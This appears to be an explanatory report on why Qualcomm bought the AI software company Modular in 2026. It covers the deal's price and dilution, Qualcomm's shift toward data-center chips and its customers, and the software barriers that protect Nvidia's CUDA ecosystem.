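# Why Qualcomm bought Modular in 2026

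## What did Qualcomm buy, and what reasons did it give?

Modular is a Californian software company whose products let one AI model run on chips from several makers. It sells no chips of its own. Qualcomm, the San Diego chip designer best known for its smartphone processors, agreed on 24 June 2026 to buy Modular for shares then worth about $3.9 billion, and completed the purchase five weeks later. Qualcomm wanted Modular's software, which sits between an AI model and the chip that runs it.

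### The two companies

Qualcomm, founded in 1985, mainly designs chips and licenses patents on wireless technology. Its revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended on 27 September, was $43.1 billion, down 3 percent from the year before, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time*. 凤凰网's *高通第四季度营收同比下降8%，汽车业务营收增89%首破20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same results, breaks down the revenue by business. Revenue from phone chips, the source of the decline, fell 13 percent to $24.1 billion. Car chips rose 52 percent to $6.0 billion, and chips for what Qualcomm calls the internet of things (which includes PCs, headsets, factory equipment, network gear and robots) rose 8 percent to $7.1 billion. Of the remaining $5.9 billion, $5.6 billion came from patent licensing, and those royalties also come mainly from phone sales. Qualcomm's businesses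 in other devices are growing, but phones still account for roughly two-thirds of its revenue.

Chris Lattner and Tim Davis founded Modular in 2022. Both had worked on Google's in-house AI chip, the TPU. Lattner had already built two widely used programming technologies, the open-source compiler toolkit LLVM and Apple's programming language Swift, and had briefly run Tesla's Autopilot software. The news report *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion* put Modular's staff at around 150 and its previous valuation at $1.6 billion, from a $250 million funding round nine months before the deal. Its products are Mojo, a programming language; MAX, software for running AI models and serving them to users; and Modular Cloud, a service that runs models across many machines. Modular was in an awkward position because it partnered with large chipmakers and cloud companies while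 offering an alternative to their own software.

### From a question to a chip

When someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, the chatbot uses a model to produce the answer. A model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, often billions of them, called parameters. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters over weeks or months until the model predicts text well. Inference is the use of the finished model, which happens each time someone asks a question.

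Inference on the egg question begins with software splitting it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turning each one into a list of numbers. The model multiplies those numbers by its parameters, layer after layer, to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, perhaps "About", adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. In a typical model, each new token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, or about 3.2 trillion for a 200-token answer. With millions of users, inference can easily cost more than the developer spent on training.

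An AI accelerator does this arithmetic much faster than an ordinary processor because it carries out thousands of multiplications at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most familiar accelerators. Google's TPU is a custom design for the same job, and a neural processing unit (NPU) is a small, low-power accelerator usually built into a phone, PC or car chip. The computing happens at the edge if the NPU in the user's phone works out the egg answer, and in the cloud if the phone sends the question to a data center. Small models fit on a phone, but the largest need many data-center accelerators working together.

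The model is a description of operations to perform, but an accelerator can execute only instructions written for its own design. Several layers of software, together called the software stack, translate the model into those instructions and manage its use. One layer takes in questions from many users and schedules them. The layer below it breaks the model into individual operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Each operation has a kernel, a small program that performs it, and a compiler translates the kernel's code into instructions for the particular chip.

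Kernels cause much of the difficulty for a company that wants to sell a new accelerator. A fast kernel depends on physical details of the chip, such as how much memory sits next to the arithmetic units and how large a block of numbers they accept at a time. A kernel tuned for one maker's chip may run badly on another's, or not run at all, and then an engineer has to rewrite it. Modular's business is to reduce that rewriting, and a later section describes how.

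### The deal and its price

Bloomberg Law's *Qualcomm Is Said to Near Deal for AI Software Firm Modular* (2026) reported on the evening of 22 June, New York time, that the two companies were in advanced talks at a valuation of about $4 billion. It cited people familiar with the matter, who thought an announcement might come within weeks. Qualcomm announced the deal on 24 June, the day of its Investor Day in New York. Qualcomm (2026) had scheduled that event in April to present its plans for growth and diversification to shareholders and analysts.

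Qualcomm's press release did not give a price. The company did disclose that it would pay entirely in its own stock and expected to issue up to 19.2 million shares to Modular's owners, according to ANI's *Qualcomm Acquires AI Software Firm Modular for $4B* (2026). Qualcomm's shares traded at $207.25 on the morning of the announcement, up 1.53 percent, according to finanzen.at's *QUALCOMM Aktie*, so they had closed at about $204 the day before. At that price, 19.2 million shares were worth about $3.9 billion.

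Since Qualcomm had promised shares and not a sum of money, the value of the deal rose and fell with the stock market, and by a good deal:

| Day (2026) | Qualcomm share price | Shares | Value of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June, before the leak | about $222 | up to 19.2 million | about $4.3 billion |
| 23 June, last close before the announcement | about $204 | up to 19.2 million | about $3.9 billion |
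| 24 June, if 14 percent above the previous close | about $233 | up to 19.2 million | about $4.5 billion |
| 28 July, completion | about $172 | 18 million | about $3.1 billion |

*Qualcomm shares jump 14% on Modular acquisition, guidance upgrade* (Deutscher, 2026) attributes the jump to both the acquisition and the higher financial forecasts Qualcomm issued the same day. The jump therefore doesn't show how investors judged the acquisition alone, and neither does the 8 percent drop on 23 June, the day after the leak.

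The last row comes from Qualcomm's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the filing, Qualcomm completed the purchase on 28 July, a day before it told the press. Qualcomm valued Modular at approximately $3.1 billion, based on its own closing share price on 28 July. It paid mainly with 18 million new shares, which implies a price of about $172 each. The value had fallen by around $800 million since the announcement, mostly because Qualcomm's share price had dropped. About $250 million of the fall came from the smaller number of shares.

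For Qualcomm's existing shareholders, the better measure of cost is dilution, the reduction in their share of the company when new shares are issued. The announced maximum of 19.2 million new shares equals about 1.8 percent of the 1,070 million outstanding on 2 November, as reported in Qualcomm's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). But that count already includes the shares issued for Modular. Qualcomm actually issued 18 million shares, and 1,050 million existed just before completion, so the dilution was 1.7 percent. An investor who had owned 1 percent of Qualcomm before the deal owned about 0.983 percent after it. Qualcomm issued far fewer shares for Modular than the 42 million it bought back in the nine months to June.

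To retain "certain executives", Qualcomm issued them 4 million of the 18 million shares, worth around $700 million, on condition that they work for four years after the deal. Qualcomm will record some of that $700 million as pay, spread over time, and the rest as part of the purchase price, so the price of Modular in its accounts should be somewhat below $3.1 billion. It made a similar arrangement in December 2025 when it bought Alphawave, which makes high-speed connections for data centers. Executives there received shares worth $746 million, partly tied to four years of service.

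*Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion* reported that the deal included $300 million for Modular's employees, but Qualcomm's quarterly note on the acquisition doesn't include that figure. The $300 million could be a separate pool for staff below executive rank or overlap with the $700 million, so adding the two figures or treating one as a correction of the other would be a guess.

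Lattner, until then Modular's chief executive, became Qualcomm's executive vice president of advanced AI software and platforms. In its completion notice, *Qualcomm Completes Acquisition of Modular* (2026), Qualcomm also promised to keep Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud as products and brands and to invest more in them. When the deal was announced, the plan was for Modular's whole team to join Qualcomm and for Modular to remain a standalone entity in Los Altos for the foreseeable future.

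### The reasons Qualcomm gave

*Qualcomm to Acquire Modular* (Qualcomm, 2026), the press release of 24 June, gives the official case for the purchase. Qualcomm argues that the spread of AI now depends less on what models can do than on how efficiently they run, and that the measure that matters is performance per watt, the useful work a chip does for each watt of power it draws. Better software can raise that measure without any change to the hardware, so a chipmaker can improve its chips' performance by buying a software company. In an invented example, an accelerator produces 1,000 chatbot tokens a second on 500 watts, or two tokens per second per watt. If better kernels raise its output to 1,200 tokens a second on the same power, the figure rises to 2.4 and each answer uses a sixth less electricity.

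The rest of the release is almost entirely about the future. Qualcomm "expected" the acquisition to strengthen its software and thought it would be "well positioned" to help customers. Qualcomm made one large claim about the present, that Modular's platform already runs models with "industry-leading performance" on many types of chip without a rewrite for each. It gave no benchmark for this and named no chip, rival product or customer that would let a reader check it. Nor did it identify any Qualcomm chip already running Modular's software, which is what a prospective buyer would most want to know. The release is therefore good evidence of what Qualcomm wanted from Modular but very weak evidence that Qualcomm would get it. This is not unusual for a merger announcement, and it doesn't make the claims false.

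Qualcomm's first reason was to get its chips more widely adopted. It said it hoped to win over developers, companies that sell devices under their own brands (OEMs), companies that design and build devices for others to sell (ODMs), cloud providers, and creators of AI models. Each of these groups affects which chips get used. The team behind the egg-boiling chatbot, for instance, will probably skip a chip if supporting it means months of writing kernels, however good the hardware is. Qualcomm's reasoning is that familiar, ready-made software removes this obstacle. The release doesn't include an estimate of how many developers already use Modular's tools, so it is unclear how large an audience Qualcomm was buying.

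Qualcomm also wanted what it called a "silicon-agnostic compute layer", meaning software that works the same way on any chip, whether in a phone, a factory or a data center. The chatbot's developers could then use the same tools to have the phone answer easy questions and the cloud answer hard ones. Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, connected this to how he expects data centers to change. He predicts a move toward "disaggregated, multi-vendor architectures", in which one make of chip might process the user's question and another, better suited to the task, generate the answer. If that happens, software that works with only one vendor's chips will be a handicap. But software that works the same way on any chip makes it as easy for customers to leave Qualcomm as to join it, which Qualcomm did not address in the announcement. Its promise to keep Modular's software open to other makers'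 hardware therefore conflicts with its wish to sell more of its own.

Qualcomm's remaining reason was that the purchase would enlarge its opportunity in data centers and give its new AI hardware "optimal day-zero performance", meaning good speed from the day a chip goes on sale. New accelerators often fall short of this because the kernels tuned for the previous chip don't suit the new one, and customers who have already bought the hardware have to wait while engineers retune them. A compiler team inside the company can begin that work before the chip exists. This benefit is plausible, and unlike the broader claims about ecosystems, it can be tested by outsiders, who can measure how fast popular models run on Qualcomm's next data-center chips in their first weeks.

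This reason also has the least existing business behind it. In the quarter that ended four days after the announcement, Qualcomm still reported its data-center business together with its government work and other small operations. Together, they brought in $165 million of Qualcomm's $9.9 billion total revenue.

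## Why does Qualcomm want to sell chips to data centers?

Qualcomm wants to sell chips to data centers because its phone business is shrinking and its other chip businesses, though growing, are too small to make up the loss. It has tried to enter this market before, with little success. This time it has some very large customers, but almost all of the revenue it has promised investors is still to come.

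### A shrinking phone business

In the quarter to September 2026, Qualcomm's revenue from phone chips was $5.14 billion, 26 percent less than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网. It fell by about $1.8 billion. Revenue from car chips nearly doubled to $1.99 billion, and revenue from the internet of things rose 4 percent to $1.89 billion. Together those gains came to about $1.0 billion, which replaced little more than half of the lost phone revenue.

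One cause is a shortage of memory chips. Every phone needs memory as well as a processor, and memory makers have been moving factory capacity to the kind of memory that AI accelerators use. Qualcomm's managers blamed AI data centers for the shortage on their February call with analysts (LSEG, *Q1 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call*, 2026). *The chips are down* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that expensive memory has forced phone makers to raise their prices, so people are buying fewer phones. The AI boom is therefore hurting Qualcomm's main business, and selling to data centers would at least give the company a share of the spending behind the shortage.

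Qualcomm is also losing Apple's chip business. For years Apple has bought modems, the chips that connect a phone to the mobile network, from Qualcomm. It is now replacing them with its own, as Prior (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. Qualcomm will keep collecting royalties from Apple, which has renewed its long-term patent license. The memory shortage will probably end at some point, but Apple is unlikely to come back after spending years developing its own modem.

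Qualcomm is also earning less on the chips it does sell. The pretax margin of its chip division fell to 24 percent from 29 percent a year earlier, according to Prior's article of 15 November. Manufacturing, packaging and memory have all become more expensive. Qualcomm is raising its prices in response, but doesn't expect the full benefit until the second half of fiscal 2027.

Until recently, Qualcomm planned to reduce its dependence on phones by expanding its car and connected-device businesses. It aimed to earn $22 billion a year outside phones by fiscal 2029, all of it from those two businesses. On 24 June 2026, the day it announced the Modular purchase, Qualcomm (2026) raised that target to $40 billion. Data centers account for at least $15 billion of the extra $18 billion, and cars for $2 billion. If Qualcomm meets the new target, phones will bring in about a third of its chip revenue,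 compared with 65 percent in fiscal 2026.

Qualcomm argues that a latecomer can still win business largely because of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. Tony Pialis, who runs its data-center business, said at the company's investor day that one request to an agent can multiply the number of inference requests by 50 to 100 and generate more than a million tokens (Qualcomm, 2026). A data center's power supply is limited, so the number of tokens it can sell depends on how many it generates per watt. Qualcomm has spent decades designing chips for battery-powered devices and believes that this skill will carry over to data centers. It may, but a phone chip saves much of its energy by switching off whatever isn't in use, and an accelerator in a busy data center has far fewer chances to do that.

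### Two earlier attempts

In November 2017, Qualcomm launched Centriq, a server processor offered as an alternative to Intel's, but abandoned it in 2018 while cutting costs. Its next attempt was the Cloud AI 100, an inference accelerator announced in 2019.

Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, told investors in June 2026 that the purpose of the Cloud AI 100 had been to learn how to mature the company's software. This may be partly hindsight, since Qualcomm also meant to sell the chip, but it suggests that Qualcomm already regarded software as its weak point in data centers before it bought Modular. Amon also said the company could now get a new model running on its accelerator within 24 hours, though that is easier than making the model run fast.

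### Four product lines

Qualcomm now plans to sell four kinds of data-center product, most of them under the Dragonfly brand. They reach the market at different times:

| Product | What it does | Timetable | Customers named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Moves data between chips, racks and buildings | On sale, with revenue since fiscal 2026 | Amazon |
| Custom silicon | Does whatever one customer specifies | Revenue from the last quarter of 2026 | Amazon |
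| AI200 | Accelerator with phone-type memory | Launch planned for 2026 | HUMAIN |
| AI250 | Accelerator with first-generation HBC | Samples in mid-2027 | HUMAIN |
| AI300 | Accelerator with second-generation HBC | Samples in 2028 | None |
| C1000 | General-purpose server processor | Production from the second half of 2028 | Meta |

The connectivity products came from Alphawave, which Qualcomm agreed to buy in June 2025 (Qualcomm, 2025). Pialis founded Alphawave and was its chief executive. Accelerators that run a large model together have to exchange results constantly, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. Alphawave's technology covers distances from a few millimeters, between two pieces of silicon in one package, to about 20 kilometers, between buildings.

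In custom silicon, the customer supplies a specification and Qualcomm helps turn it into a chip, then manages the manufacturing. Qualcomm can contribute its own processor designs and Alphawave's links. Pialis said in June that Qualcomm had won two major custom silicon deals with hyperscalers in his first six months.

Of these products, the accelerators compete most directly with Nvidia's, and Modular's software matters most for them. Qualcomm sells them as cards and as complete racks, and plans a new generation every year. The dates in the table for the AI250 and AI300 are for "commercial sampling", when customers receive early units to test. Large orders normally come later.

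The C1000 is an ordinary processor, or CPU, with more than 250 cores. Agents need many CPUs because much of their work, such as searching a database or running a program, isn't the kind of arithmetic that accelerators are good at. Based on specifications, Qualcomm estimates that the C1000 will deliver more than twice the performance per watt of the server processors its competitors sell now. But the C1000 isn't due until 2028, and competitors will have replaced those processors by then.

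### Putting the processor under the memory

High-bandwidth compute (HBC) is the main technical reason Qualcomm gives for expecting its accelerators to beat others. It is designed to reduce the time and energy that accelerators spend fetching data from memory.

To generate a token, an accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 8 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. If the memory's bandwidth, the rate at which it delivers data, is 8,000 gigabytes a second, the accelerator can read the whole model 1,000 times a second. It therefore can't generate more than 1,000 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is.

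Most data-center accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Thousands of wires carry data sideways between the two, which uses a lot of power and gives off heat. Some rivals rely on SRAM, a type of memory inside the processor itself. It is very fast but takes up so much space that a chip can hold only a little of it. HBC puts the processor directly underneath a stack of DRAM, the dense memory also used in HBM, so data travels only a very short vertical distance. Qualcomm wants to get close to the speed of SRAM with the capacity of HBM.

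All the performance figures for HBC come from Qualcomm and describe designs, since customers won't receive samples until mid-2027. In its product announcement, Qualcomm (2026) claims that an AI250 card will have an "effective" bandwidth of 133 terabytes a second, 18 times the AI200's, and that the AI300 will have 54 times the AI200's. For the 8-gigabyte model, the ceiling would rise from about 920 tokens a second on the AI200 to 16,600 on the AI250 and 50,000 on the AI300.

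The gain in practice would probably be smaller. Data centers usually process requests from many users at once, so the chip can read the parameters once for all of them, and arithmetic may then become the bottleneck. HBC should help most when one user wants a long answer quickly, as in writing code. Qualcomm also doesn't define "effective" in the announcement, so the 133 terabytes is hard to compare with other companies' figures.

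Qualcomm compares its memory with each rival technology on the measure where that rival is weaker. It claims six times the bandwidth per watt of HBM, which has plenty of capacity, and 200 times the capacity per watt of SRAM, which has plenty of bandwidth. Pialis also told investors that the new products would produce up to eight times as many tokens per watt as traditional GPUs. In the written announcement, the figure is four to eight times and refers to memory bandwidth per watt. That claim is narrower and safer to rely on, because more bandwidth does not produce proportionally more tokens when something else is the limit.

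### What the customers have agreed to

Qualcomm has named four large data-center customers or partners. Their public commitments differ a great deal, and Amazon's is the most detailed.

On 8 September 2026, Qualcomm (2026) announced that it would work with Amazon on several generations of custom inference chips and on optical links that carry up to 1.6 terabits a second. Amazon could buy up to $60 billion of chips and related products, according to Reuters' *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with Amazon* (2026), but neither company has announced a minimum.

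To encourage the purchases, Qualcomm gave Amazon a warrant, a right to buy 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each. The warrant expires on 3 September 2036 (The Next Web, *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS*, 2026). Amazon gains the right in stages. The conditions include commercial arrangements, purchase orders and actual purchases, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that advised Qualcomm. Amazon may therefore gain the right to buy some of the shares before it has bought many chips.

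The $4 billion figure given for the warrant in news reports is roughly what Amazon would pay for the shares. Its profit on each share would be the difference between $161.26 and the market price. At $165.68, which Prior gave as a recent closing price in early December, the whole warrant would yield an immediate profit of about $110 million. If Qualcomm's share price doubled from $161.26, the profit would be about $4 billion, equivalent to a discount of nearly 7 percent on $60 billion of purchases. Existing shareholders would bear that cost through dilution. The warrant covers more shares than the 18 million Qualcomm issued to buy Modular.

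In June, Qualcomm and Meta announced an agreement involving the C1000, under which Qualcomm would supply several generations of processors for Meta's data centers (Qualcomm, 2026). They gave no quantity or price. Meta's choice is a good sign for the design, but it won't bring in revenue soon because production starts in the second half of 2028.

HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, was Qualcomm's first data-center customer. In October 2025, HUMAIN said it aimed to install 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 racks, starting in 2026. That would be a large amount of hardware for a new supplier. Some of it appears to be in use, since Qualcomm announced in August 2026 that Adobe was moving AI workloads onto HUMAIN's platform, which runs on Qualcomm chips.

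Microsoft has made the smallest public commitment. Before playing a video of its chief executive, Satya Nadella, Pialis told investors they would hear how Microsoft would deploy HBC in its Azure data centers. In the video, Nadella praised the technology's cost and performance and looked forward to "building on that together". He didn't mention Azure, an order, a quantity or a date. Qualcomm's written product announcement that day named more than 30 supporting companies, but not Microsoft. Nadella's statement isn't evidence of a sale, though Microsoft may well be testing HBC or planning to buy it.

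### The targets and the results so far

Qualcomm aims for $5 billion of data-center revenue in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, and more than $15 billion in fiscal 2029. Beyond that, it hopes to win more than 5 percent of a market that it expects to be worth $1 trillion, which would mean more than $50 billion a year.

Qualcomm hasn't published its data-center revenue for fiscal 2026 separately, but its other figures set an upper limit. The chip and licensing divisions brought in all but about $480 million of the year's $43.24 billion in adjusted revenue. Data-center sales made up only part of that remainder, so the 2027 target is at least ten times Qualcomm's 2026 data-center revenue.

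Qualcomm is also counting on data centers for much of the company-wide growth it has promised. With its June-quarter results, Qualcomm (2026) forecast that revenue outside phones would grow by more than 60 percent in fiscal 2027, after 24 percent in fiscal 2026. Growth of 60 percent would add roughly $8 billion in revenue, and more than half of that would have to come from data centers.

Custom silicon should make up most of the $5 billion. Akash Palkhiwala, the chief financial officer, told analysts in June that it would be by far the largest part and that two hyperscalers would each spend more than $1 billion on it during the year. Connectivity is another part, and accelerators will contribute only toward the end of the year, with HUMAIN as a significant customer. Palkhiwala did not give a total for any of the three. Since the AI250 will only be sampling in mid-2027, most of the accelerator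 revenue that year will presumably come from the AI200, which has no HBC. The C1000 will contribute nothing until 2028.

Palkhiwala also said that the revenue was not concentrated, which is hard to reconcile with his own breakdown. Two customers account for most of the $5 billion, as Prior pointed out in an article of 4 December. If either slowed its purchases, Qualcomm would probably miss the target. Qualcomm has not named them, but Amazon is presumably one. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked whether orders already covered the whole $5 billion, Palkhiwala said only that he had high confidence in the forecast.

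Qualcomm expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, to be slightly lower on custom silicon than on its other business, because a hyperscaler that orders in bulk to its own specification can bargain for a low price. But it expects its operating margin, which also subtracts research and overheads, to be higher, because it needs to spend less on developing and marketing the chips.

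Qualcomm kept the 2027 target when it reported its results on 4 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). It also set a target of more than $650 million for the quarter to December. Wheatley reports the $650 million as revenue already earned in the quarter to September. That can't be right, because phones, cars and the internet of things account for all of the chip division's sales, and only about $120 million of that quarter's adjusted revenue came from outside the chip and licensing divisions.

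Even if Qualcomm earns $650 million in the December quarter, it will need an average of $1.45 billion in each of the next three quarters to reach $5 billion. Amon said in November that the obstacle was supply: "If I had more supply, I would probably be doing better." In June he had said that Qualcomm had secured enough manufacturing capacity and memory for the full $5 billion. Both statements can be true if Qualcomm has enough supply to meet the target but not to exceed it. Without order figures, outsiders can't check whether demand exceeds supply.

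Qualcomm began shipping AI processors to cloud data centers in October and will report its December quarter on 2 February 2027. Meeting the $650 million target would be good evidence that it can design and deliver chips for hyperscalers, but would show very little about demand for Qualcomm's own accelerators, which are not due to bring in significant revenue until later in the year.

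## Why is Nvidia's software hard for a rival chipmaker to overcome?

A company that replaces its Nvidia accelerators with Qualcomm's also has to replace much of the software that runs on them. Nvidia has spent twenty years building that software, and all but the largest customers would save too little on hardware to pay for the move. Inference is easier to move than training, but Nvidia's sales have not visibly suffered yet.

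### The layers of Nvidia's software

Nvidia launched CUDA in 2006 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for work other than graphics. The name now covers a stack of products, whose layers Lattner (2025) describes in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 2*. When he wrote it, he was running Modular, which sells an alternative. Latent Space's *The Shape of Compute*, a podcast page for AI engineers, called his series both a masterclass and a pitch for Modular. His list of layers agrees with Nvidia's own documents, but his complaints about how hard CUDA is to use deserve more caution.

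The bottom layer consists of a language and a compiler. A programmer writes a kernel in a version of C++, and Nvidia's compiler translates it into a lower-level code called PTX. Nvidia's driver then runs that code on the GPU and moves data in and out of memory. Engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek wrote some code directly in PTX, which let them skip one layer of Nvidia's software, but they were still using another, and PTX works only on Nvidia's GPUs. Many people were referring to this in early 2025 when they said DeepSeek had "bypassed" CUDA.

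Most AI developers never write a kernel. They describe a model in PyTorch, a free framework that Meta released in 2016, and PyTorch picks a ready-made kernel for each operation. On Nvidia's chips many of those kernels come from Nvidia's libraries, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices and cuDNN for other neural-network operations. Lattner points out that a kernel written for one generation of Nvidia GPU usually works on the next, but often runs far below the new chip's best speed. Nvidia retunes its libraries for every generation, which spares its customers the work. A rival has to do the same for its own chips, with far fewer sales to pay for it.

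Another layer handles communication between chips. When a large model runs on several accelerators, engineers split each matrix multiplication among them. Each chip then has only part of every sum, so the chips have to add up the parts and share the total before they can continue. Programmers call this an all-reduce. Nvidia has tuned its library of such routines, *NCCL* (pronounced "nickel"), for its own GPUs and network equipment.

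In a hypothetical example, a model has 80 layers and runs two all-reduces in each, or 160 per token. Everything else takes 10 milliseconds per token. If each all-reduce takes 10 microseconds, the model generates 86 tokens a second for one user. If each takes 30 microseconds, it generates 68, even though the chips do arithmetic just as fast.

Serving software runs on top of all this. TensorRT-LLM optimizes language models for Nvidia's hardware, Triton Inference Server passes users' requests to the models, and a newer product, Dynamo, coordinates inference across many GPUs. In 2021, OpenAI released an unrelated programming language for writing kernels, also called Triton. It is open source and works on AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's.

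At the June investor day, a TD Cowen analyst asked how mature Qualcomm's data-center software was. According to Qualcomm's transcript, Amon answered that it supported "Triton", among other industry standards, but didn't say whether he meant the server or the language of that name. Supporting the server would let customers send requests to Qualcomm's chips through familiar software, while supporting the language, which is harder and more valuable, would let them reuse kernels.

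Nvidia's customers also depend on its tools for finding slow or faulty code, and on engineers who know how to use them. According to the *Business* section of Nvidia's annual filing, more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and its other software tools, and more than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software. Few of those developers can write a fast kernel, but a company that needs someone who can will find far more candidates for Nvidia's chips than for Qualcomm's.

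### What breaks when a model moves

Suppose the egg-boiling chatbot runs well on Nvidia's GPUs and its owner wants to try another maker's accelerator. If that maker has connected its chip to PyTorch, the standard operations should work without much trouble, but any kernels the chatbot's engineers wrote in CUDA have to be translated or rewritten. AMD's GPUs are similar enough to Nvidia's that AMD can offer HIP, a close imitation of the CUDA language, and tools that translate much of the code automatically. For an accelerator with a very different design, the engineers have to write new kernels. Until they do, the operations that depend on those kernels either fail or run on an ordinary processor, which can slow down the chatbot.

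Introl's *NVIDIA's Unassailable Position*, a vendor's blog post, lists several of the replacements needed for a move to AMD. AMD's *RCCL Documentation* describes another, a communication library with the same main routines as NCCL. Together with a common choice of serving software, they give an idea of the work:

| Job | On Nvidia | On AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Writing kernels | CUDA | HIP |
| Ready-made neural-network kernels | cuDNN | MIOpen |
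| Communication between chips | NCCL | RCCL |
| Serving a language model | TensorRT-LLM | vLLM |
| Finding slow code | Nsight | AMD's own profiling tools |

Even if a rival's library matches Nvidia's, a model may not run as fast on the rival's accelerators. If those accelerators have more memory or slower links, engineers have to divide the model among them differently. They also have to choose new settings for the serving software, such as how many users' requests to process together.

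Next the engineers have to check the model's answers. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the result. On a chip that kept only three digits, 100 plus 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again give 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 would round to 101. Real chips keep more digits but do billions of additions, so the model's probabilities come out slightly different. When two tokens are almost tied, the chatbot may pick the other one and continue with a different answer. Most of these differences are harmless, but errors from a faulty kernel can look much the same at first, so the engineers have to repeat their quality tests to tell them apart.

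The chatbot now works, but it may be too slow to be worth the move. Engineers have to find and retune the operations that slow it down, then repeat some of this work for each new model or chip. In The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*, Lattner says that writing code is a small part of building software and that tuning it for production is the hard part. Even when AI agents write the new kernels, someone has to make sure they are correct and fast.

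### When switching pays

Switching to a rival's chips pays when the yearly saving on hardware is larger than the yearly cost of porting the software and keeping it working. Suppose a rival's accelerators are 20 percent cheaper for the same work, and the move takes 20 engineers at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. A company that spends $50 million a year on accelerators would save $10 million, just enough to pay the engineers. A company that spends $500 million would save $100 million. The larger company doesn't need ten times as many engineers, because a kernel written once runs on any number of identical chips.

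This example favors the rival because it assumes that the ported software runs at full speed. If the new chips do 10 percent less work than planned, the customer has to buy 11 percent more of them. The saving falls from 20 to 11 percent, so the company has to spend $90 million a year on accelerators to break even. If the chips do 20 percent less work, there is no saving at all. Introl claims that a 20 percent advantage on paper turns into a 20 percent disadvantage in practice, but gives no measurements. In this example, that would require the chips to do a third less work than planned.

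Nvidia could also lower its prices. It reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter to October 2026, so a product it sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. A 20 percent price cut would eliminate the rival's advantage and still leave Nvidia with a gross margin above 68 percent.

Hyperscalers spend billions of dollars a year on accelerators, so they can easily afford a porting team. For most other companies, switching from Nvidia makes sense only if someone else does the porting. In the October quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, came from AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Some AI clouds are large enough to pay for porting themselves, but they rent their machines to customers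 whose code already uses CUDA, so they have to buy chips those customers can use.

Qualcomm's first big data-center deals are for custom silicon, with hyperscalers that can write their own software. To sell its accelerators more widely, it has to take over most of the porting work from its customers.

### Attempts at a common platform

Soon after CUDA appeared, Nvidia's rivals began trying to make it easier to switch to other chips. Apple started OpenCL, and the Khronos Group, an industry consortium, published it as an open standard in 2008. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all supported it. A kernel written in OpenCL could run on any of their chips, but programmers still had to tune it for each one. The companies also had to agree on every new feature, so the standard fell behind the hardware. When Nvidia added special circuits for multiplying matrices in 2017, OpenCL had no standard way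 to use them. It also lacked a widely used equivalent of cuDNN, and developers built the main AI frameworks around CUDA instead.

AMD released its own platform, ROCm, in 2016 and made it deliberately similar to CUDA. For years it supported few GPUs and had a reputation for bugs. It is now a practical choice for inference. PyTorch and vLLM run on it, and Microsoft and Oracle use AMD's MI300X accelerator at scale in their clouds, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. But after ten years, AMD still hasn't matched CUDA. TechInsights' *AMD steps up efforts to break CUDA lock-in* (2026) describes Nvidia's advantage as durable and suggests that start-ups working on compilers and memory use could make AMD a credible alternative. AMD's GPUs resemble Nvidia's, but Qualcomm's accelerators aren't GPUs, so Qualcomm can borrow less from CUDA's design.

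Intel's oneAPI, launched in 2020, was meant to let developers program ordinary processors, GPUs and other accelerators with one set of tools. It struggled mainly because Intel sold too few data-center accelerators to give developers a reason to learn it, and Intel's Gaudi AI chips relied mainly on separate software. In 2023 the UXL Foundation, an industry group with Qualcomm as a founding member, took over the effort to make oneAPI a shared standard. Qualcomm's purchase of Modular in 2026 suggests that it didn't expect that effort to be enough.

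OpenXLA grew out of XLA, the compiler Google uses for its TPUs. Google and other companies, including Amazon, AMD and Nvidia, turned XLA into a shared project in 2022. The compiler generates most of the chip's code, so developers write fewer kernels by hand. It works well enough for Google to run its largest models on TPUs, and Amazon's software for its Trainium accelerators also uses it. Elsewhere it has spread more slowly, partly because most developers work in PyTorch, which wasn't designed around XLA. A general compiler also tends to miss optimizations that experts build into handwritten kernels for new types of model.

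ROCm and OpenXLA have made the most progress against Nvidia's software, and each is backed by a company that has many of its own chips in use. Modular had no such backer before Qualcomm bought it, and Qualcomm doesn't yet have many data-center accelerators in use.

### Is Nvidia's hold weaker for inference?

Inference, or running a trained model, is probably easier to move to a rival's chips than training is. Training a large model can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks, all constantly exchanging results, while researchers keep changing the code. Inference needs far fewer chips for each copy of the model, uses fewer kinds of operation and may run the same model for months. Engineers therefore have less to port, and a cheaper chip saves money on every answer.

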